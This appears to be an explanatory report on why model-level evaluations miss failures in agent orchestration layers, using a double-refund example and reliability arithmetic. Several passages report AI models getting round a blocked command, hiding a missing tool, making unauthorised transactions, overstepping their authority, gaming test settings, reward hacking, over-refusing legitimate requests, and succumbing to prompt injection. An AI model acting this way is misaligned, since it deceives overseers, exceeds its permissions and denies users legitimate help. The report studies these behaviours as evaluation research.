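# Why model-card evaluations miss orchestration-layer failures in AI agents, and what pipeline-level diagnostics would need to measure

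## What a model card tests and what the orchestration layer does

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and acts on the results until it stops. The model itself only produces text. The orchestration layer is the software that prepares the model's input, carries out its tool calls, keeps the records, and handles retries and stopping. A packaged orchestration layer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the research tool mini-SWE-agent, is called a harness, or in some studies a scaffold. The pipeline consists of the model, the orchestration layer, the tools and the state they change. State is whatever persists between steps, such as database records, files or the conversation history.

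Developers mostly publish tests of the model, which appear in model cards. But an agent can fail even when its model makes no errors, so it matters which failures those tests could have caught.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a developer's published document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the form, proposing a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. By then, commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and the failures had come to light only when the people affected reported them after release. The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its core is the breakdown of results by group and by combinations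 of groups, because a good average can hide a group on which the model does badly. In the sample card for a smile detector, a much larger share of "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for any other group.

Both sample cards describe a model that takes one input and returns one score (the second rates the toxicity of comments). Such a model needs little software around it, but that software still affects the results. The smile detector's card gives every error rate at a decision threshold of 0.5, and a product with a different threshold will make different errors. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for results under different "instrumentation", such as cameras and lenses, and different "environments", such as light and humidity. The format therefore covered some of the model's surroundings from the start, and a developer could extend it to report one score per harness, as one might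 report one per camera. But a camera affects what goes into the model, while a harness also acts on what comes out and feeds the consequences back in, and the template has no section for that. Mitchell and colleagues presented the card as only "one transparency tool among many".

System cards were introduced a few years later to address part of this gap. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier can flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier cannot describe either product. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes a system card as having a diagram of all components, including human reviewers and ordinary code, a link to each model's own card, and a walkthrough in which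 the reader follows one example input through the system and can alter it. Meta's pilot covered how Instagram ranks its feed.

This mainly describes which parts a system has and how they connect. Following one input that passes through without problems shows little about how the parts fail. The US telecommunications agency NTIA adopted the distinction between the two kinds of card in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), which notes that real documents differ widely in breadth and depth. tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a router and several models but focuses its evaluations on particular models. A system card is a published document meant to cover the assembled system, but many documents with this name mainly test the model.

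### One turn of the agent loop

One example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer bought a lamp for 50 dollars and a vase for 30. The vase arrived broken, and the customer wants a refund for it. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds through a payment service. The shop's policy is to refund only the damaged item, so the agent should issue one refund of 30 dollars.

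The table follows the turn in which the agent, having looked up the order, pays the money back.

| Step | Who performs it | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Build the context | Software | Joins policy, tool descriptions, order record and the customer's message into one input |
| Call the model | Software sends, model generates | The model returns a request to refund 30 dollars |
| Parse the output | Software | Extracts the tool's name, the order number and the amount |
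| Execute the call | Software and tool | Checks permissions and sends the request to the payment service |
| Write state | Tool and software | The service moves the money; the shop's database marks the vase as refunded |
| Append the result | Software | Adds the service's confirmation to the conversation history |
| Retry, trim or stop | Mostly software | Resends after a timeout, shortens a long history, or ends the loop |

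Two companies have described their agent loops in enough detail to fill in the table: OpenAI in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) and Anthropic in its developer documentation, *How the agent loop works*. The loops are nearly the same, but the two accounts define a turn differently. For Bolin, a turn runs from the user's message to the final reply and may contain hundreds of tool calls. The table uses Anthropic's definition, which counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn.

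In the first step, two separate pieces of software shape the input before the model receives it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, places instructions, tool definitions, a description of what the agent's shell commands are allowed to access, and the current working directory before the user's message. OpenAI's server then puts the first items in order and adds its own system message.

The tool call that runs can differ from the one the model wrote. Anthropic's software lets a developer intercept, modify or block any tool call before it runs. If the developer's rules block a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Otherwise the software runs the tool and adds the call and its output to the history, which becomes part of the model's next input.

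That history grows until it nearly fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Both harnesses then compact it, replacing the older part with something shorter. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. If a shop put its refund policy in the opening message, the policy could be missing forty turns later. The model ends the loop by replying without a tool call, but the software can end it sooner through a cap on turns or spending. Anthropic sets neither cap by default.

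Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this division of labour into a formula. Let *s*ₜ be the agent's state at step *t*: the full context and any lasting memory. The harness selects and formats some of it, written *c*(*s*ₜ), and the model π draws its next action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on that selection alone:

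*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *c*(*s*ₜ) )

The harness then uses the action and whatever the tools returned to produce the next state. A model can ask for more information by calling a tool, but the answer also arrives through *c*. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model. This empirical claim is disputed, but the formula doesn't depend on it.

"Orchestration" has several meanings. Bolin uses it for the software that mediates between user, model and tools. OpenAI's documentation page *Orchestrating multiple agents* uses it both for a model planning its own steps and for code that fixes the steps in advance. Anthropic's list of built-in tools uses it as a heading for tools that the model itself calls, for instance to start a subagent, a helper agent with a fresh history. Here, the orchestration layer always means the software. The model chooses tools and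 asks for subagents, while the layer includes the code that starts a subagent and passes its answer back. "Harness" also has two meanings. Engineers at Anthropic distinguish the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades the results.

### Three ways to get the refund wrong

Suppose the model has the correct policy and order record in its context but requests a refund of 80 dollars, the price of the whole order. The software sends the request unchanged, and the shop overpays by 50 dollars. This is a model failure because the context was sufficient and the output was wrong. A tester can find it easily by giving the model a few hundred orders along with the policy and comparing the refunds it requests with the correct amounts.

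Now suppose the model correctly requests a refund of 30 dollars. The payment service sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation gets back. The tool's wrapper, a few lines of code around the payment call, times out and sends the request again. The service processes it as a new refund, so the customer receives 60 dollars in total, but the wrapper passes only one confirmation to the model. This is a layer failure, one that the orchestration layer causes and that would occur with any model.

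According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, when a connection fails, the client might not know whether the payment company received or executed the request. Retrying is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that executing it twice has the same effect as executing it once. To achieve this, the client sends the same unique key with every attempt, and the service recognises the repeat and returns the first result. Checkout.com, another payment company, protects refunds and other operations this way, according to its documentation page *Idempotency*. The orchestration layer has to use these protections when it retries a request.

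Idempotency keys are easier to get wrong in an agent than in a web shop. Stripe's client libraries can generate keys automatically, but a program that retries across separate library calls, as an agent may well do, has to create and store the key itself. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes retries by the agent's runtime and by the model itself, which may repeat a call because the earlier result has dropped out of its context. An automatic key that covers only the library's own retries does not prevent duplicates when the runtime runs the whole step again. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (2026), opens with a customer who received three refunds for one return after the refund tool had timed out twice. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but Stripe's engineers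 warn about the same mechanism.

In that story, all three payment requests returned a success code. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong result or state with no error raised, and the agent's own account will not reveal it. Anthropic's evaluation guide gives a similar example. A flight-booking agent may end by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

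The third kind of failure, an interaction failure, appears only with a particular pairing of model and orchestration layer. Suppose the shop's developers do send a key, and compute it as a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. If the wrapper resends the identical request after a timeout, the key stays the same and the service pays only once. But the wrapper might pass the timeout to the model instead. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that the model then writes a new request instead of replaying the saved one, and may reword a field or reorder the fields. If "vase broken" becomes "vase arrived broken", the fingerprint changes and the service pays again. The same harness would have been safe with a model that repeated its request word for word. Building the key from the order and item numbers would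 also have prevented the second payment, since Stripe returns an error when a known key arrives with different contents.

Pairing a model with a particular harness can also make the model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a case from an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, in which a newer model seemed to have improved. The model tended to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

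Whether a duplicate refund is a layer failure or an interaction failure depends on where the retry happens. If the wrapper resends the payment before the model receives any error, no model can prevent the second refund, so it is a layer failure. If the wrapper reports the timeout to the model, some models might check for an existing refund before retrying and others might not, so the same 30-dollar loss is an interaction failure. The shop's accounts look identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record of what the wrapper did, or an experiment that swaps either the model or the wrapper.

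### What a test of the model can reach

A component-level evaluation tests one part, usually the model, and idealises the rest or holds it fixed. A pipeline-level evaluation tests the whole pipeline in the configuration its operator deploys. The question is which failures a test of the model cannot reveal, even if it is done well. We therefore set aside small samples, leaked test questions and careless grading, which better testing would fix. We also assume that the tester knows exactly how the model responds to any context, which is π in the notation above.

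The tester still does not know *c*, the selection that the shop's harness makes. The tester can remove the refund policy from the context and watch the model overpay, but testing the model alone will not show how often the shop's software trims the policy away. The tester also does not know what happens to an action after the model produces it. When the wrapper pays twice, the model's output is the same as in a good run, so a test that scores only outputs cannot detect the failure. Model tests can partly cover interaction failures. A tester can measure how often a model rewords a repeated call, but that rate is of little use without knowing how the harness builds its keys.

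In practice, few agent tests isolate the model this way. A model cannot fix software or book a flight without some harness, and Zhang and colleagues stress that the model and harness jointly produce every such score. These benchmarks can therefore expose failures in the harness the testers used. The results may not carry over to the shop if it runs a different harness or different settings, so tairc would have a reviewer ask which configuration the supplier tested and which one it will deploy.

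Testing the deployed pipeline can still miss a failure, because the event that triggers it may be rare. A thousand trial refunds over a good network might not include one lost confirmation. Fault injection deals with this by breaking one part on purpose to see what the pipeline and its monitors do. In this case, the tester discards the confirmation and counts the payments. To find the cause, the tester needs a trace, which is the record of one run, made up of spans. Each span records one step's inputs, outputs, timing and status. If the layer writes one span per tool call instead of one per attempt, the trace will show the double refund as a single slow success. Two other runs help the tester interpret the trace. A rerun repeats the same configuration unchanged, to show how much the results vary by chance. A reference run is a known fault-free run on the same input. For the broken vase, the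 reference run contains one request to the payment service, while the faulty run contains two.

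## What published model and system cards say about the surrounding system

The shop in the refund example has to choose a model before it has a pipeline to trace, so it relies on the model's published card and perhaps a card for a finished agent that a supplier has built on the model. The leading developers' cards now include a good deal of agent testing. Suppliers of finished agents publish much less, although they write the software that sends and resends the payments.

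### Cards for models and cards for agents

Most published models are thinly documented, even apart from their use in agents. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. If a card has no evaluation section, a team building an agent with that model has no result from the card to apply to its own harness.

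*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers finished agents. It describes 30 widely used products that act with a high degree of autonomy, with 45 fields for each based on public information and correspondence with developers. Of the 1,350 fields, 227 had no public information. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56 per cent) were empty, compared with about 8 per cent of all the other fields.

| What the developer has published | Agents, out of 30 |
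|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Information on testing by outsiders | 7 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 |

Four of the 30 agents covered in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* have their own cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Nearly all 30 products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a company that builds on another company's model can usually cite a card for the model but rarely one for its own software.

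These counts measure what suppliers publish, and a supplier may test thoroughly without releasing the results. The researchers also chose prominent products, so the shares don't describe agents in general. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), lead author Staufer argues that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. That may well be right, but a survey of documents can't establish it. The eight safety fields cover guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), risk and safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. They are fairly coarse, so a supplier could fill in all of them without mentioning what happens when a payment confirmation gets lost.

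### What the 2026 cards test

Some model cards now test more than the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of tool use, computer use and resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page for the agent to find. In one set of 1,810 such attacks, repeated up to 15 times per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

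The card also gives some detail about the software used in each test. The table lists five of them.

| Test | Software around the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting a blocked command | A second model in Codex vets risky commands; each run starts just after a refusal | Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, Astra in none |
| Admitting that a tool is missing | Search is unavailable, and the developer prompt used in OpenAI's products is left out | Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra |
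| Working in office applications | Realistic email, browser and sales software, with and without the default confirmation policy | Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases without the policy, 3.0% with it |
| Repeating internal coding tasks | The production Codex harness, with a language model imitating the tools | 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks |
| Handling malicious email | The dots agent, which receives 500 simulated emails per run | No successful attack in 100 runs |

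OpenAI deliberately ran the first two tests, and many others in the card, without safeguards or instructions that its products include, to measure how the model behaves when nothing else restrains it. This gives a cautious estimate as long as the surrounding software only prevents harm. But if a wrapper makes a payment twice, it causes harm that the bare model would not have caused, so the bare model's score is too favourable.

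The office test is closer to what the shop needs. The confirmation policy is a text that tells the model when to ask the user for approval, for instance before a purchase. With the policy in its context, Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. The policy made much less difference for Astra. The card's figures show that a shop running Sol in its own harness without the policy would get a very different agent from the one OpenAI ships.

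The coding test is the closest the card comes to a pipeline-level evaluation. OpenAI took real tasks that its employees had given Codex, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce a new final turn in the production harness with that harness's own system prompt. A language model simulated the tool responses, with some ability to run code in a reconstructed workspace. To check the realism, OpenAI had another model try to distinguish real runs from simulated ones. It mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. That is good enough for studying Astra's actions, but the test reveals little about timeouts or lost confirmations, because these occur only if the simulating model generates them.

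On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer. OpenAI tested the product as well as the model by comparing two harnesses running the same model. In a harder version of the office test, the overall rate of severe misalignment was 0.84 per cent in the dots harness and slightly higher in the Codex harness. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness code, because the two set-ups also had different confirmation policies and dots gave the policy higher priority.

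Another dots test measured overstepping across a series of tasks, which a single-task test would miss. The agent received an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and a final task, all in the same environment, while the limits of its authority changed between tasks. Monitors flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6 per cent of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7 per cent with ten. OpenAI also tested the reviewer that vets commands, which is itself part of the orchestration layer, on doctored runs and on 5,000 real employee requests.

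Anthropic's cards show a similar mixture. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model, when used in Claude Code, refuses malicious cybersecurity requests more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives separate single-agent and multi-agent scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It later lowered the multi-agent score from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent, after a check found 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, released with different safeguards.

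Some of what these cards describe is orchestration, though they don't call it that. One safeguard in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card hands the conversation to an Opus model, so the software decides which model answers. The same card reports that Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product. A company that uses the model through its own harness doesn't get that prompt and has to find its own remedy.

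The tests still don't cover the layer's routine work. OpenAI's alignment tests and its dots appendix specify reasoning effort and time budgets, but not retry rules, timeouts or a method for shortening a long history. None of these tests drops a confirmation after a tool has acted, or counts how often a call took effect. The missing search tool comes closest, but the model can see that fault, so the test measures whether the model reports it. Even an honest model can't report a fault that its wrapper hides, as in the double refund.

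### An audit of sixteen benchmarks

Cards take many of their scores from public benchmarks, so they share the benchmarks' limits. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders rate 16 benchmarks on eight properties that matter once people use a system, such as asking about unclear requests, keeping track of earlier turns, and helping the user check an answer. The coders scored each property 0, 1 or 2 and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (the measure discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1).

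All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on helping the user check the answer. Fifteen also scored 0 on letting the user steer how the system works. τ-bench, which puts tool-using agents into customer-service conversations governed by a company's policies, scored 1. The source of a benchmark's data made little difference. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations, but it covers almost none of the eight properties because it grades single responses.

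A second study tested whether the surrounding set-up changes these properties. It ran each of three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) with four scaffolds, and coders rated the 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold was used. The scaffolds were ways of prompting the model to act as a plain chatbot, ask for clarification first, propose a plan and wait for approval, or help the user verify the answer. The verification scaffold raised Claude's average checkability score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four. Llama's score changed little and was highest with the plain chatbot scaffold.

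In this report's terms, that is an interaction between the model and the orchestration layer. It concerns only how the software builds the context, because the scaffolds use different prompts but execute calls and keep state in the same way. With 15 transcripts per combination, a small effect on GPT-4o could have gone unnoticed.

The evidence doesn't support the abstract's bolder conclusion that the gap "cannot be closed at the model level". Nobody in the study trained a model to volunteer its assumptions and sources, and such a model might do well under every scaffold. The audit found that existing benchmarks don't score this behaviour, but it didn't show that a test of the model couldn't. In the body of the paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues say more carefully that scaffolding closes the gap for some models and leaves others unchanged. That is enough to support their demand that the configuration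 be stated along with the result.

### Whether the duty to document attaches to the model or the system

The European Union's AI Act sets separate documentation duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of high-risk AI systems. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the duties for models.

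Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form about the model, including the kinds of system it can be built into. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Although this chapter explicitly covers models and not AI systems, signatories are expected to consider foreseeable surrounding software when they assess risks, and to evaluate the model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use. Testing only bare text output would not meet this expectation. Signatories send the full report to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

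Only the Act's rules for high-risk systems require documentation of how the software components fit together. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, but not issuing refunds for an online shop. So although the model provider has to document the model with its likely surroundings in mind, the shop has no comparable duty to describe the wrapper that issues a refund twice.

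### The proposal to disclose the harness

Zhang and colleagues want every published agent score to include a description of the harness that produced it. They point out that readers use these scores to compare models, follow the field's progress, and decide whether to deploy an agent. Only the last use is well defined, because each score belongs to one model in one harness. They accept two ways of comparing models. Testers can run all models in a single named harness, or vary both models and harnesses and report how much each contributes. The first method gives a clean ranking that holds only for that harness, since its design may suit some models better than others. They don't expect averaging over many benchmarks to solve the problem, because harness effects may not cancel out.

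Small details of a test setup can be decisive, and the cards include two that readers could not have worked out from the scores. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Some interim versions of Astra worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true", and OpenAI has since retired the test. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.8, which had listed a resource limit of one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when the budget was actually unlimited.

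One can object that such details often make no difference, and *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) offers some support. It examines automated audits for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. When the auditing agent had real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, its transcripts passed for real use 32.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.6 per cent, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. For that behaviour, the cruder set-up gave much the same result, though establishing this required testing both.

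A more practical difficulty is that a description of the harness could be out of date within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the company also updated the Codex harness at launch to make computer use faster, and another company put the model into its own agent, Devin, the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed less than eleven weeks after Astra's, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several other cards and addenda from the same autumn. Still, OpenAI made six dated changes to the Astra card in September alone, so it can evidently keep such a record current. Even a harness version number next to each score would help, provided the developer logs what changed between versions.

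Developers also can't test every harness their models end up in. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces the same two models for ChatGPT Work, for Codex and for the API that other companies use to build their own agents. Only the builders of those agents can describe their harnesses, and the AI Agent Index suggests that few would do so unprompted. Builders who watch their live systems closely may still miss failures such as the double refund, which would count as a completed task. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that figures such as clicks, response times and completed tasks record whether the operator's goals are met, and can miss what matters to the user.

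The remaining reason to leave out details of the harness is secrecy. Competitors would like to copy the engineering, and a full description of the safeguards could help attackers, which is one reason OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report. The trade-secret argument is weaker for the basic loop, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both already described publicly.

Suppliers can also disclose what the harness controls without publishing its code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses a short map that shows whether the harness or the model makes each critical decision, such as whether to retry, how to remove duplicates and when to submit. A language model can draft the map from the harness's source code. In each of three runs, it classified 13 or 14 of 15 decisions correctly, so a supplier could produce a map in-house with little effort and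 keep the code private. For the refund agent, the map would show that the wrapper decides whether to retry, but not whether it sends the same key each time.

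## Why component scores do not determine how the pipeline behaves

Even if every part of the refund agent had a published test score, the shop couldn't calculate from them how often its refunds will go wrong. The scores don't show whether the parts tend to fail in the same runs, what the software does with a correct output, or which rare conditions cause failures that an average hides.

### Twenty steps at 98 per cent

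Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds in 98 per cent of runs. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so about one run in three fails.

The step scores can't confirm that the failures are independent. In 100 runs, each step fails twice, which makes 40 step failures in total. If they all fall in different runs, 40 runs fail and 60 succeed. If all 20 steps fail in the same two runs, 98 succeed. Nothing outside this range is possible, because 40 failures can't spoil more than 40 runs, and a step that fails in two runs spoils at least those two. For *n* steps with failure rates ε₁ to εₙ, the general rule (the Fréchet bounds) is:

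max(0, 1 − Σεᵢ) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ 1 − max εᵢ

With 50 steps at 98 per cent, the lower limit reaches zero. The limits also assume that each step scores 98 per cent inside the pipeline. A component test usually supplies correct input, whereas step 12 of a real run gets whatever step 11 produced, along with a longer history. If that makes step 12 less reliable, the pipeline's success rate could fall below even the 60 per cent limit.

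*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pass rates on chains of subtasks with the rates predicted if each subtask succeeds independently. It gave 19 models single subtasks and chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35 per cent for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7 per cent. Across all models, excluding two environments with many chains that no model passed, the predicted rate was 41.4 per cent and the actual rate was 74.4 per cent.

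Part of this gap comes from the grader, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that subtask depends on, so an agent can skip or fail an intermediate subtask and still pass. The failures also clustered. Of the 169 runs in which the agent left the right data in the system but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, 167 came from two of the nine environments. When failures share a cause like this, multiplying the step scores underestimates how often the pipeline succeeds.

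Other researchers expect the opposite error. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agent failures, long runs may go wrong more often than a constant error rate predicts, because most agents are poor at detecting and undoing early mistakes. A derivation in the appendix of *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that positively correlated errors lower the chance that every step succeeds. This can't be right for two steps with fixed scores, because the chance that both succeed is the product of their scores plus the covariance of their outcomes, so a positive covariance raises it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independence as a useful baseline rather than an established law, which fits the evidence better than either prediction.

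Checking and retrying steps changes the figure again. Suppose the software checks every step, catches a share *d* of the failures, and retries each one it catches once, with the usual 98 per cent chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × *d* × 0.98. The table shows the effect on the whole task.

| Twenty steps, each 98 per cent reliable | Runs in which everything succeeds |
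|---|---|
| Failures never fall in the same run | 60% |
| Failures are independent | 67% |
| Failures always fall in the same runs | 98% |
| Independent, and a check catches half the failures | 81% |
| Independent, and a check catches all the failures | 99% |
| As with half caught, but the check also rejects 2% of correct steps, and repeating those does damage | 55% |

In the last row, adding a check makes the pipeline worse than having none. Repeating a correct order lookup is harmless, but repeating a correct payment without an idempotency key can send the money twice. The rows with better results also assume that a second attempt succeeds or fails independently of the first. If the first attempt failed because the order record was wrong, the second will fail for the same reason.

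Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, separate the two effects of recovery by continuing a run from the same point with and without it. A rescue occurs when recovery turns a failure into a success, and a harm occurs when it turns a success into a failure. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so a gain of three points could mean three rescues and no harms per hundred runs, or thirteen rescues and ten harms. The difference would matter to a shop if the harms were double payments.

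### Payments the model never sees

The next gap opens after the model has finished its part. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 refunds, and in 1 per cent of them the payment service moves the money but the confirmation arrives too late. The wrapper retries once, without an idempotency key. The expected number of duplicate refunds is:

10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100

Chance variation will usually keep the count between about 80 and 120. If each refund is 30 dollars, the shop loses about 3,000 dollars.

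The model's score does not appear in this calculation. If the shop replaced a model that gets the amount right 95 per cent of the time with a perfect one, it would eliminate the wrong amounts but still have the 100 duplicates. Even a test of the outcome would miss all 100 duplicates if it checked only whether the customer got the money.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this kind of failure in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, with a ledger of every action that took effect. In one condition, a layer below the model silently resent requests after timeouts and server errors, as many client libraries do by default. Without that layer, four models performed each action exactly once in 59 to 79 per cent of the episodes with a fault. With it, all four fell to between 48 and 51 per cent. The hidden retries removed nearly all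 the difference between the weakest and strongest models. Li injected these faults deliberately, so the percentages don't indicate how common such failures are in ordinary use.

The software around the models can supply an answer that no model wrote. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a call and ended the run. In 25 of those, the script around the agents then printed its own final answer. The people who labelled these runs for the original dataset had blamed one of the agents every time.

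### A rare fault in a large average

A pipeline-level test includes the wrapper, but its average score can still hide a fault that appears only under certain conditions. One of the incidents described below was a bug that affected only sessions the user had left idle.

Suppose a software update introduces a fault that 1 per cent of sessions trigger, and the success rate in those sessions drops from 80 to 50 per cent. The other sessions still succeed 80 per cent of the time, so the overall rate falls by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 percentage points, to 79.7 per cent.

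A tester who compares the old and new versions needs enough runs to tell this drop from chance. The usual standard is a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the power). The number of runs required for each version, or arm, is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

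Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. Distinguishing 80 from 79.7 per cent requires roughly 280,000 runs per arm, while distinguishing 80 from 50 per cent requires about 36.

The second figure applies if the tester compares only sessions that meet the trigger, in both the old and new versions. If the trace records the trigger, the tester can find 36 such sessions in about 3,600 ordinary ones per arm. If the tester can cause the condition on purpose, 36 runs per arm are enough. If the trigger were half as common, the aggregate comparison would need four times as many sessions, because the formula divides by the square of the difference, but the 36 would stay the same. However, somebody first has to suspect the trigger, and if there are many possible triggers, the tester has to repeat the comparison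 for each one.

Typical benchmarks are far too small to detect the effect by comparing aggregate success rates. With 500 independent tasks per version, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, eight times the effect. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, but a benchmark that never triggers the fault cannot reveal it, however many tasks it has.

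Whether a difference of 0.3 points matters depends on the consequences of each failure. Thirty extra failures in 10,000 sessions may be tolerable if the user only has to ask again. If each one deletes a customer's records, the overall success rate is the wrong measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score safety separately from overall reliability because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still have a good average.

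### Safety as a property of the whole

Safety engineers ran into the limits of component testing long before AI agents existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) writes that common accident models assume some component failed, so engineers try to make components more reliable or plan for their failure. She accepts this approach for the fairly simple electromechanical systems of the past, but not for complex systems that combine software, people and organisations. In remarks published in the trade magazine Control, she observed that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed", and attributed them to the design and interaction of the parts.

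Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Her slides for USENIX, a computing association, show a controller that acts on a system, receives feedback from it, and enforces limits on how the system's parts behave and interact. In the refund example, the limit is that the shop pays for each return at most once. The wrapper is a controller, and the payment service's confirmation is its feedback. When the confirmation goes missing, the wrapper resends the request, as its programmers intended. The payment service executes a valid request, the network loses a message, which happens occasionally, and the model has chosen the right amount.

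Whether the wrapper is faulty depends on what it is connected to, not just on its own code. The same wrapper would be safe with a payment service that recognised a second refund for the same item. The 100 duplicates came from the combination of the timeout rate, the retry rule and the missing key. An engineer who knows how the parts connect can predict this result, but the parts' separate scores don't include that information.

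In Li's experiment, a safety component called a guard made one pipeline less safe. The guard checked whether an action had already taken effect before letting the model repeat it, and notified the model of this check. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human operator for help less often and retried more. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the share of episodes with a duplicate rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The same guard helped the weakest of the four models considerably. Scoring the guard or the model separately would not have predicted either result.

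Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton apply a related idea to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing. An email that asks the reader to open a link before a deadline may be ordinary, and the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse much legitimate work. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

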